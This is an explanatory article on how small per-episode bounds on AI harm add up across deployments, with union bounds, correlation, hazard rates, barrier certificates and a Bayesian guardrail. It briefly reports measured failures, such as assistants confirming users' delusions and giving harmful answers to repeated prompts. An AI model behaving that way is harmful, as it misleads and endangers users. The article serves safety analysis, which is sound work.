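# How small bounds on harm add up across many AI deployments, copies and years

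## What a bound on harm per episode says

Engineers often express a machine's safety as an upper limit on the probability that it causes a specified harm in one flight, one treatment or one hour of operation. Researchers now want such limits for AI systems. A natural unit for them is the episode, which is one bounded run of the system, such as a conversation, a task or a flight. An episode may contain many actions. The per-episode bound, p, is a certified upper limit on the probability that one episode causes the specified harm.

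If p is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) and the system runs a billion episodes a day, it can cause, on average, one harm a day, or 365 a year, without violating the guarantee. For a single person who starts ten conversations a day, the same bound allows one harm in about 270,000 years.

A billion episodes a day is a realistic volume. By mid-2025, people were sending OpenAI's ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*). At a handful of messages per conversation, that is several hundred million conversations a day on one product. About 700 million people used ChatGPT weekly at the time. A year later, OpenAI had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

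### Where such a bound could come from

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that would give AI systems quantitative guarantees. Each approach has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and how its actions change them. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

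One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. For each sequence, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. That limit is a per-episode bound, where each order is one episode.

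In the formal version, a policy π gives the probabilities of the system's next action after any history of observations and actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than just one, because sometimes nobody knows which distribution is right. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system passes if the result lies in a permissible set. If ψ(π, m) is the probability of harm in one episode, the permissible set is the interval from 0 to p.

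The strictest form of guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification on every input, which puts the probability of harm at zero relative to the world model. A sound upper bound is weaker, because it shows only that the true probability is at or below the stated figure. An estimate that converges on the right answer as the verifier uses more computation is weaker still, since it may be too low at any point along the way. On the eleven-level scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for verifiers, ordinary testing is near the bottom and sound bounds are at level 9. All of these guarantees are subject to any errors in the world model and the specification.

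Sound bounds already exist for narrow properties of AI agents. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking an agent's behaviour at run time against a formal security policy when some of the checks are unreliable. For example, a detector of personal information may fail with some probability each time the agent calls it. The method computes an upper limit on the probability that the agent violates the policy, and the limit holds however the checks' failures are correlated.

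*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares quantitative risk bounds to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but concludes that the methods available at the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems.

### The unit of the bound

A bound of "one in a billion" is meaningless without a unit. An action is a single step with some effect, such as sending a message or running a command. A copy is one running instance of the system, and an operating hour is one copy running for one hour. Exposure, written N, is the total number of episodes across all copies over the period considered.

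Suppose again that a system runs a billion episodes a day, and that each episode takes six minutes and contains 20 actions. That comes to 100 million operating hours a day, or about 4.2 million copies working round the clock. The same figure then permits very different amounts of harm:

| One in a billion per … | Daily volume | Average harm allowed |
|---|---|---|
| action | 20 billion actions | 20 a day |
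| episode | 1 billion episodes | 1 a day |
| operating hour | 100 million hours | 1 in 10 days |
| copy per year | 4.2 million copies running | 1 in about 240 years |

The first and last lines differ by a factor of about 1.75 million, the number of actions one copy takes in a year.

The period a bound covers matters as much as its unit. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could deploy a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. The length of that period determines how much exposure one certificate has to cover.

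Aviation has had to settle these conventions in detail. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the "average probability per flight hour". This is the number of times a failure should occur over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes should fly. (The FAA's "exposure time" is something else: the time between two moments at which an item is known to be working.)

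An hourly average can hide a risk concentrated in one moment. If a failure can happen only on landing, with probability 10⁻⁸ per flight, then over a ten-hour flight it averages 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is the FAA's guideline for catastrophic failures. To prevent this averaging, the FAA applies the requirement per flight when a failure is confined to certain phases of flight, and converts to an hourly figure by dividing by one hour, whatever the flight's length. The landing failure therefore counts as 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the guideline. The same problem arises with an AI agent that can do serious damage only when it transfers money, since thousands of harmless file reads would lower its average rate of harm per action.

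For some systems the right unit is the demand, an occasion when someone or something needs the system to act. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, explains that a rarely needed safety system can sit broken for months without consequence, so the relevant measure is the probability that it is in a failed state when a demand comes. When a system is in constant use, a failure may lead straight to an accident, so the relevant measure is how often it fails. A chatbot is clearly the second kind of system. An AI monitor whose only job is to halt a rare emergency is closer to the first, and a low failure rate per hour would be poor evidence that it will work when the emergency comes.

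### Three measures of total harm

For N episodes, each with a probability of harm of at most p, "the total risk" can refer to three quantities. The first is the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one harm across all the episodes. The second is the expected number of harms, which is at most Np even if the episodes are not independent. The third is the probability of many harms at once, such as a thousand in a day.

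The expected number of failures and the aggregate risk are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when both are small. If episodes fail independently, an expected number of 0.01 corresponds to an aggregate risk of 0.00995. At an expected number of 1 the aggregate risk is 63%, and at 10 it is 99.995%. Aggregate risk is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1 however large the expected number grows. Engineering terms have not always distinguished the two. The FAA's "average probability" is defined as a count divided by hours. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has dropped the word "probability" for a similar measure, according to its entry for *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour*.

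The third quantity depends on how the harms cluster, and a per-episode bound alone leaves that open. Here are three ways in which a billion episodes a day could go wrong:

| Pattern of harm | Expected harms per day | Probability of at least one in a day | Probability of 1,000 or more in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes fail independently | 1 | 63% | practically zero |
| On one day in 1,000, a random 1,000 episodes fail | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
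| On one day in a billion, every episode fails | 1 | 0.0000001% | 0.0000001% |

In all three rows, any given episode has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, so a certificate of 10⁻⁹ per episode would be true of each.

The most useful quantity depends on whether the harm can be repaired. For wrong payments that a bank can reverse, it is the expected number, which the operator can multiply by the cost of each case to get a figure to insure against. The aggregate risk adds little here, because at least one wrong payment in a year is practically certain if failures are independent. Clustering matters if repair depends on scarce help. Hospitals that could treat one wrongly medicated patient a day might not cope with a thousand on the same day.

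Limits can account for clustering by using what Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve, which gives the yearly frequency of harmful events of each size. The first pattern in the table would appear on this curve as 365 small events a year, and the second as one event of a thousand harms about every three years.

The aggregate risk is the relevant measure for a single irreversible catastrophe. An expected number of 365 a year makes no sense for an event that can happen only once. It is also the same for all three patterns, even though the chance of a year without any harm is practically nil in the first, 69% in the second and above 99.9999% in the third. So although it is better for harms to be spread out when they are repairable and help is scarce, it is better for them to be clustered when the first harm is already final, because clustering leaves more days with none.

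The FAA's categories follow a similar division. The FAA requires failures with major but not catastrophic effects to be "remote" or rarer, where "remote" means they may occur several times over the life of a number of airplanes. A catastrophic failure must be so improbable that nobody expects it even once in the operating life of all airplanes of the type. For AI, choosing which total to measure is a separate question from deciding how small that total must be to be acceptable.

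### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability can describe either chance or ignorance. Aleatory uncertainty is chance drawn afresh each time. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) uses the standard example of a fair coin toss, whose result no amount of further study will make predictable. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about a fact that is the same every time. The University of Dundee's *Example: coin toss* includes here the possibility that the coin is double-sided, which anyone can settle by looking at both sides.

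Suppose one coin is fair, and another is either double-headed or double-tailed, with even odds. Each has a 50% chance of landing heads on a single toss, so one toss can't tell them apart. Over ten tosses, the expected number of heads is five for both. But the chance of at least one head is 99.9% with the fair coin and 50% with the trick coin. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024 with the fair coin and 1 in 2 with the trick coin.

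If heads stands for harm, the two coins have the same probability of harm per episode and the same expected number of harms, but they differ on both of the other measures. Luck averages out over many tosses, but the way the trick coin was made does not, because it is the same on every toss.

Uncertainty about the same event can change from aleatory to epistemic. In *Example: guessing coin 1*, also from the University of Dundee, a player tosses coins and hides the result. The uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic once the coins have landed, although the person guessing sees no difference. A trained model is like a coin that has landed, because whether it has a particular flaw is already settled, and the answer is the same in every identical copy. The distinction is not always this clear. Definitions in machine learning conflict, and ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric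 and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* argues that a strict split is harmful for many practical tasks. For adding up risk over many episodes, the useful test is whether the uncertain thing is drawn again in each episode or fixed once for all of them.

### A ceiling, not a forecast

The one harm a day in the opening example is the most that the bound allows on average. The true rate may be far lower, and a verifier that works properly will often leave such a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to overstate a system's possible effects where the models cannot capture them exactly. Where human behaviour is too complex to predict, they propose that the model list a range of possible behaviours and the verifier check the specification against each one. A bound that covers the worst behaviour on the list will be higher than the rate of harm with the people who actually use the system.

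A bound can also be far above the actual rate when we don't know whether failures are independent. Suppose two redundant filters each miss at most one in 100 dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, both miss the same request at most once in 10,000 times. If we don't know that they are independent, the lowest bound we can justify is one in 100, because the filters might miss exactly the same requests. The actual rate could be anywhere from zero to one in 100.

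Two systems with the same certificate can therefore have very different records. Suppose both run a billion episodes a day with a bound of 10⁻⁹ per episode. If one has a true rate of 10⁻¹², it would cause about one harm every three years, while if the other's true rate equals the bound, it would cause about one a day. A buyer or regulator cannot tell from the certificate which system they have, so they need other evidence before counting on the lower rate.

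## Adding the bounds together, with and without independence

### The union bound

The simplest way to bound the risk across many episodes is to add the bounds for each one. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the probability of harm in each of N episodes is at most p, the probability of harm in at least one of them is therefore at most Np.

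To see why, suppose each episode scores 1 if it causes harm and 0 if it does not, and let S be the total number of harms. Let a separate mark be 1 if there was any harm and 0 if there was none. The mark can never exceed S, because both are 0 when there are no harms, and S is at least 1 when the mark is 1. The average of the mark therefore cannot exceed the average of S. The average of the mark is the aggregate risk, and the average of S is the expected number of harms. That expected number is the sum of the episodes' probabilities of harm, which is at most Np, so the aggregate risk is also at most Np.

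This argument does not require independence. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when failures in different episodes are correlated, so the expected number of harms is at most Np.

This makes expected numbers easy to calculate from measured rates. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, for example because the assistant confirmed a user's delusion. They calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. That average would be correct even if these conversations came in waves.

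*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses the same multiplication. In tests that repeated each of 90 safety-related prompts 100 times, 5.4% of the answers from the open model Gemma 3N were harmful, compared with 1.3% from GPT-OSS-20B. That comes to 5,361 and 1,262 harmful answers per 100,000 such prompts. Broadwater describes the calculation as assuming independence, but it requires only that the rates stay the same.

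### Independent episodes

If the episodes are independent, we can do slightly better than adding. Each one avoids harm with probability at least 1 − p, so all N avoid it with probability at least (1 − p)^N. The aggregate risk is then at most

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For small p, this product formula is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so the answer depends almost entirely on the product Np. With p at one in a billion, the two rules compare as follows:

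| Episodes (N) | Union bound (Np) | Product formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 0.0009995 |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 0.632 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10 | 0.99995 |

The union bound is higher because it counts a period with two harms twice. While Np is small, such periods are rare, so the relative excess is only about Np/2, which is 0.05% for a million episodes and 5% for 100 million. Once Np reaches 1, the union bound no longer limits the aggregate risk, since no probability can exceed 1. A system that runs a billion episodes a day reaches Np = 1 on its first day.

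The approximation 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ nε is accurate only when nε is small. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply it to a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, where nε is 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs a day, but the probability of at least one is only 63%.

Their experiments are a good example of real independence. They sent each of 313 harmful requests to several language models 10,000 times. Repeated answers to one request are independent of each other because the model, request and settings stay fixed and the software draws new random numbers for every answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The gap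 can be this large because, by the product formula, a request with only a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each attempt has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts.

### Bounds that hold whatever has happened so far

The product formula can hold as an upper bound even when episodes are not independent. Suppose that each episode's probability of harm, given that no earlier episode has caused harm, is at most p. This conditional probability is called the hazard rate. The first episode avoids harm with probability at least 1 − p. If it does, the second also avoids harm with probability at least 1 − p, so both avoid harm with probability at least (1 − p)². By the same reasoning, all N episodes avoid harm with probability at least (1 − p)^N, so the probability of any harm is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. The episodes can influence one another in any way that keeps the hazard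 rate at or below p.

A bound on each episode's chance of harm does not bound the hazard rate, which is the chance of harm in an episode given that no earlier one caused harm. For example, a program might have a counter that overflows on every tenth run and causes harm. If nobody knows the counter's starting value, any given run has a 10% chance of causing harm. The product formula gives a 65% chance of harm over ten runs (1 − 0.9^10), but the true chance is 100%. After nine harmless runs, the tenth is certain to cause harm, so the hazard rate has risen from 10% to 100%.

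A bound on the average risk per episode is weaker still. If a certificate only limits the average risk over a billion episodes to 10⁻⁹, one of those episodes could be certain to cause harm while all the others are harmless. The aggregate risk would then be 100%, but the product formula gives 63%. The union bound holds in both examples because it depends only on the sum of the probabilities.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the product formula to allow for errors in the world model. They argue that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε bounds only the unconditional chance of an error at each step, we can conclude only that the probability of safety is at least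 1 − nε. With ε at one in 1,000, the two formulas give 90.5% and 90% over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the first gives 37% and the second gives zero, which is no assurance at all.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a bound that does depend on the history. They consider a system that holds many theories of how the world works and updates the probability of each as data arrive. Before each action, a guardrail calculates the probability of harm under every theory that is still plausible enough, and blocks the action if the highest figure exceeds a threshold. They prove that, if the true theory is among the candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest figure is never below the true probability of harm given everything the system has observed, at any time or in any context.

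If the observations reveal whether harm has occurred, a bound for every history also covers the histories without harm, as the product formula requires. We then add δ to allow for the chance that the guardrail's figure is too low at some point. If harm can go unnoticed, the argument has a gap, because a history with no observed harm may still contain harm.

Even a valid bound on the hazard rate gives little protection if the bound is too high. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 0.1 probability of harm, would lead to harm about 93% of the time. In their simulated game, even a guardrail that had access to the true probabilities allowed frequent harm when its threshold was 0.1.

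### How far dependence can move the total

Suppose now that each episode's probability of harm is exactly p. The aggregate risk is lowest when either all the episodes fail or none do. It is then p, however many episodes there are. The aggregate risk is highest when no two episodes can both fail. It is then Np, because no failures are double counted. If Np exceeds 1, some overlap is unavoidable, and the highest possible aggregate risk is 1.

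For a million episodes at one in a billion each, the aggregate risk could therefore be anywhere from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. Independence gives 0.0009995, almost the top of this range. Assuming independence could therefore overstate the risk about a million times, but could hardly understate it. It understates the risk most when Np = 1, where mutually exclusive failures make harm certain but the product formula gives 63%, so the true risk is 1.58 times the calculated one.

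In practice, dependence often comes from something that affects many episodes at once. Suppose that a system can cause harm only when an outside service is down, which happens on one day in ten. On those days the rate of harm is 10⁻⁸ per episode, and on other days it is zero. At a billion episodes a day, this means about ten harms on each day the service is down and none on other days, so the expected number is still one a day. But the probability of at least one harm on a randomly chosen day is about 10%, compared with 63% if the harms were independent.

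The same is true whenever the episodes share a rate that varies or is unknown but are otherwise independent, as when every copy has a flaw or none does. The product formula, applied to the average rate, then matches or overstates the aggregate risk.

The error goes the other way when harm requires several safeguards to fail at once. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of different sensors that detect objects for a self-driving car and different models that screen for malicious inputs. As with the two redundant filters earlier, we can multiply the failure rates only if the failures are independent.

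How much difference does a modest correlation make? The correlation, ρ, is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the components always fail together. For two components that each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p at 1%, the results are:

| Event | Independent (ρ = 0) | Correlated (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one component fails | 1.99% | 1.89% |
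| Both components fail | 0.01% | 0.109% |

The correlation reduces the chance of at least one failure by about 5%, but it makes a joint failure 11 times as likely. The error from assuming independence is larger for more reliable components. If each fails only one time in 1,000, the same correlation makes a joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

A safety case might multiply the failure rates of three filters to get a per-episode bound, then use the product formula to extend that bound to a billion episodes. If the filters' failures are positively correlated, the first step underestimates the risk, and if harms across episodes are positively correlated, the second step overestimates it. The second error can't be relied on to offset the first, because the two correlations can have different causes.

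### How correlation spreads the count

Correlation does not affect the expected number of harms, but it can greatly affect how far the actual number is from it. The usual measure of this spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected number. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical deviation.

If every episode fails with probability p and every pair of episodes has the same correlation ρ, the variance of the number of harms is

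Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

This rearranges a formula that Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori use in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* for problems such as loan defaults. Each of the N episodes adds p(1 − p) to the variance, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other episodes. If the episodes are independent, ρ is zero and only the p(1 − p) terms remain.

Because the formula multiplies ρ by N − 1, a correlation that nobody could detect between two episodes can dominate the total over a billion. Here are the results for a billion episodes at one in a billion each, where the expected number of harms is always 1:

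| Correlation between any two episodes | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 1,000 | about 32 |
| 1 | about 1 billion | about 31,600 |

The correlation is about one in a million if a random 1,000 episodes fail together on one day in 1,000. It is 1 if all episodes fail together on one day in a billion. In the outside-service example, a correlation of only about nine in a billion raises the variance from 1 to 10.

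Correlation can also be negative, which makes the number of failures vary less than it would under independence, but a large deployment leaves little room for this. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) contains a short proof that a correlation shared by m events cannot be below −1/(m − 1), because the variance of their sum would otherwise be negative. For a billion episodes, the limit is about minus one in a billion. At that limit, exactly one episode in our example would fail every day. Negative correlation can therefore lower the standard deviation only from 1 to 0, while positive correlation can raise it to more than 30,000.

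The same formula applies to safety tests. Broadwater warns that uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if repeated answers are correlated, for example because of temporary effects on the servers. For 100 answers with a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times what it would be if they were independent. The margin of error should therefore be 3.3 times as wide, and the 100 answers give only as much precision as about nine independent ones.

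### Unequal episodes

So far, every episode has had the same probability of harm, or at least the same bound, but some requests are far more dangerous than others. If episode i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of harms is the sum of the pᵢ. If the episodes are independent, the aggregate risk is 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ).

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this formula to study requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. For each request, they measure the probability that the model's answer contains a particular piece of harmful information. Much of the total risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. But they also find that many small probabilities can add up to a high total risk even when no single request has a high probability.

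Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a request asking how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 × 10⁻¹². For a version that asked for ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender, they estimated 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times as high. The exact ratio is uncertain because the lower figure is too small to check by simply repeating the request. But even if the other 24 versions carried no risk, the average over the 25 would be 6 × 10⁻⁵, and a test of only the original wording would have missed almost all of that risk.

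Now suppose that one episode in 1,000 takes place in a dangerous context, such as a conversation with someone in a mental health crisis:

| Context | Share of episodes | Probability of harm per episode | Expected harms per billion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| Dangerous | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

The average chance of harm is about one in a billion per episode, but 0.1% of the episodes account for 99.9% of the expected harms. A person who has ten conversations a day, all in the dangerous context, can expect one harm in about 270 years, compared with one in about 270,000 years at the average rate. A thousand such people could expect three or four harms a year in total.

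Dangerous contexts arise for a small share of users. According to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If a harm can happen only to those users, and they use ChatGPT as much as everyone else, their risk is about 670 times the average for all users.

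The subject of a conversation also matters. Sharma and colleagues estimated how often a conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Over 100 conversations, a user could expect about eight such conversations if all were about relationships, but fewer than one if all were about code. These conversations could disempower the user, but they are not confirmed cases of harm.

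One advantage of concentrated risk is that developers can see where to work. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes changes, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced undesired responses by 65–80%. In the example above, an 80% reduction in the dangerous context would remove almost 80% of all expected harms, while making every ordinary conversation perfectly safe would remove only 0.1%.

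An average bound can also stop being true without any change to the system. If the dangerous context comes up in one episode in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the average rate of harm rises tenfold. This could happen if the product becomes popular with a new group of users, or if attackers seek out the requests that work and repeat them.

A bound that holds in every context does not have this weakness, but it can greatly overstate the total. In the example it would have to be 10⁻⁶, since that is the rate in the dangerous context. Over a billion episodes, that bound allows 1,000 harms, although the expected number is only about one. To get a total that is both safe and realistic, the operator needs a separate bound for each kind of context and an upper limit on how often each occurs.

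## From one step to years of operation

### When eventual harm is certain

The totals so far cover a fixed number of episodes. Many AI systems have no planned end date, so their lifetime risk depends on how the hazard rate changes over time.

Suppose a deployment has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, given that it has not caused one yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for T years is 0.99^T, which is 90% for ten years, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. With any constant hazard rate above zero, this chance approaches zero over time, because each year multiplies it by the same number below 1. A lower rate only delays this. If each episode has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm and a billion episodes run each day, the chance of having avoided harm halves about every 17 hours.

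Lifetime risk can therefore stay below 100% only if the hazard rate falls fast enough. Let hₜ be the hazard rate at step t. The chance of avoiding harm forever is the product of (1 − hₜ) over all steps. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), this product is at most e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + …)). If the sum of the hazard rates grows without limit, the chance of avoiding harm goes to zero.

If the hazard rates have a finite sum, and no single step is certain to cause harm, the chance of never causing harm stays above zero. After some step, the remaining hazard rates add up to less than one half, so by the union bound, the risk from then on is below one half. Only finitely many steps come before that point, so there is also some chance of getting through them without harm.

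| Hazard rate in year t | Risk over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
| 1% / t | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |
| 1% / t² | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

A hazard rate of 1%/t makes harm eventually certain, but the total risk would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50%. In practice, the total risk over the period that matters is more informative than whether harm is eventually certain.

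### Barrier certificates

Engineers can bound the risk over many steps without working out the hazard rate at each one. The usual tool is a stochastic barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. Higher numbers roughly mean that the system is closer to danger. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, set out the standard conditions:

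1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. B is at most γ in every state where the system can start.
4. From any safe state, one step raises B by at most c on average.

If all four hold, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most γ + cT.

For the proof, suppose the system freezes as soon as it enters an unsafe state, so that B stops changing. The average of B over all possible runs starts at γ or less and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most γ + cT. B is at least 1 in every run that has reached an unsafe state and at least 0 in all others, so the probability of having reached an unsafe state is at most the average of B, and therefore at most γ + cT. The same reasoning proves the union bound, with the number of harms in place of B.

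A robot that moves 1 cm left or right each second with equal odds gives an example with c above zero. Harm occurs if it gets 100 cm from the middle of its track. If x is its distance from the middle in centimetres, we can define B as x²/10,000, which reaches 1 at 100 cm. If the robot starts within 10 cm of the middle, γ is 0.01. Each step changes x² to either (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², which average x² + 1, so c is 1/10,000. Over 1,000 seconds, the risk is therefore at most 0.01 + 0.1, or 11%, while the true risk is about 0.5%. After 9,900 seconds, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

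Now suppose the track has one dangerous edge, and at each step the robot moves 1 cm away from it with probability 60% and 1 cm towards it with probability 40%. Let d be the distance to the edge in cm, and let B be (2/3)^d, which is 1 at the edge. The average of B after one step is 0.6 × (2/3)^(d+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(d−1), which equals (2/3)^d. So B does not rise on average, and c is zero. If the robot starts 20 cm from the edge, the risk is at most (2/3)²⁰, or 0.03%, however long it runs. If it starts 52 cm away, the risk is below one in a billion.

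This robot's lifetime risk stays below 100% because it tends to move further and further from danger, which makes its hazard rate fall quickly. If a wall kept it within 20 cm of the edge, a long enough run of bad steps would eventually be certain, and no certificate with c at zero could give a lifetime bound below 100%. An AI service that handles similar requests every day is more like the robot with the wall, because its hazard rate has no obvious reason to fall towards zero.

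### What current certificates achieve

Mazouz and colleagues used optimisation to find polynomial certificates for several simulated systems. In the simplest, a number grows by 5% at each step, random noise pushes it up or down, and it must stay between −1 and 1. For five steps, the certificate had a starting value of 0.076 and a total allowed rise of 0.024, so the risk of leaving that range was at most 10%. For 20 steps, the bound was 18%.

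They got lower bounds by using a different function at each step. The allowed rise can then vary from step to step, and the bound becomes γ + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T. This reduced the bounds for the same system to 2% over five steps and 10% over 20. For a simulated car with four state variables, it reduced the bound over ten steps from 88% to 13% and took about 13 minutes to compute. These bounds are far too high and cover far too few steps for a system that has to run for years.

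Neural networks can serve as certificates with much smaller bounds. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train one network to control a system and another to be its certificate. The system has to reach a goal without entering an unsafe state, and the certificate's value must decrease on average at every step until the system reaches the goal. A separate program then checks the conditions over small cells that cover the whole state space, using a limit on how fast the networks' outputs can change within a cell. If a check fails, the program either divides the cell or sends the failure back as a training example.

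A lower risk bound requires the certificate to rise more steeply between the starting states and the unsafe ones. For a bound of one in a million, it must rise from at most 1 to at least a million, and checking it takes a lot of computation. Badings and colleagues work with the certificate's logarithm instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. On four problems with two state variables, including a pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, they verified a 99.9999% probability of reaching the goal safely, in three minutes or less on average. Without their improvements, the same program could not verify more than 80% for the pendulum within half an hour.

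This guarantee has no fixed time limit, but it covers only one run from start to goal. It is a per-episode bound of one in a million that applies anew to each run, so a million runs could still bring one expected failure. The guarantee also requires known equations of motion and noise of limited size.

Scaling these methods up is an open problem. Abate, Contro and colleagues (May 2026) wrote in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that existing ways of finding certificates do not scale well to large or continuous state spaces. They propose getting certificates from reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. They prove that, with suitable rewards, the system's estimate of its future reward can be turned into a certificate that the system meets its specification with probability 1. Their proof covers continuous systems, but their experiments use small grid worlds.

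Part of the difficulty is choosing the function. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, compare barrier certificates with methods that divide the state space into a finite number of cells. With enough cells, these methods can get as close as needed to the true risk, but they require a lot of computation. Barrier certificates have no such guarantee, so a poor bound may be due to a poor choice of function rather than a dangerous system. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for continuous-time systems, although finding a suitable certificate is harder than proving that one exists.

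### A guarantee that holds at all times

A barrier certificate needs a world model that gives the probability of each possible next state. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that can start before the right theory is known. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives that action too high a probability of harm. Their proof that the true theory stays among the plausible ones uses the same mathematics as a barrier certificate with c set to zero.

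The guardrail starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it to a posterior as observations arrive. Each observation multiplies the ratio of a wrong theory's posterior to the true theory's posterior by a factor: the probability the wrong theory gave to the observation, divided by the probability the true theory gave to it. Since observations occur with the probabilities given by the true theory, the average of this factor is a sum of the wrong theory's probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. So the ratio does not rise on average.

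Adding these ratios for all the theories, including the true one, gives 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, which Bengio and colleagues call W. W does not rise on average either, so it is a supermartingale. Multiplying W by δ and by the true theory's prior gives a quantity that starts at δ, is never negative and does not rise on average, so it meets the conditions for a barrier certificate with γ = δ and c = 0. The chance that this quantity ever reaches 1 is therefore at most δ, and it reaches 1 only if the true theory's posterior falls to δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 1% and δ is 0.1%, there is at least a 99.9% chance that the posterior never falls below 0.001%.

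The guardrail can therefore ignore very improbable theories with little risk of discarding the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have posteriors of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and α is 1%. The guardrail keeps only the 90% and 9% theories. It drops the 0.9% theory because 0.9% is less than 1% of the combined 99.9%.

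The bound on harm described earlier (Proposition 4.5 in the paper) applies if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior. The combined posterior never exceeds 1, so the guardrail keeps every theory with a posterior above α. So the chance that it ever drops the true theory, and might then underestimate the risk, is at most δ.

This guarantee is time-uniform, meaning it holds at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A guarantee that held with probability 1 − δ at each time separately would be much weaker, because the chance that it failed at least once over T steps could be as high as Tδ.

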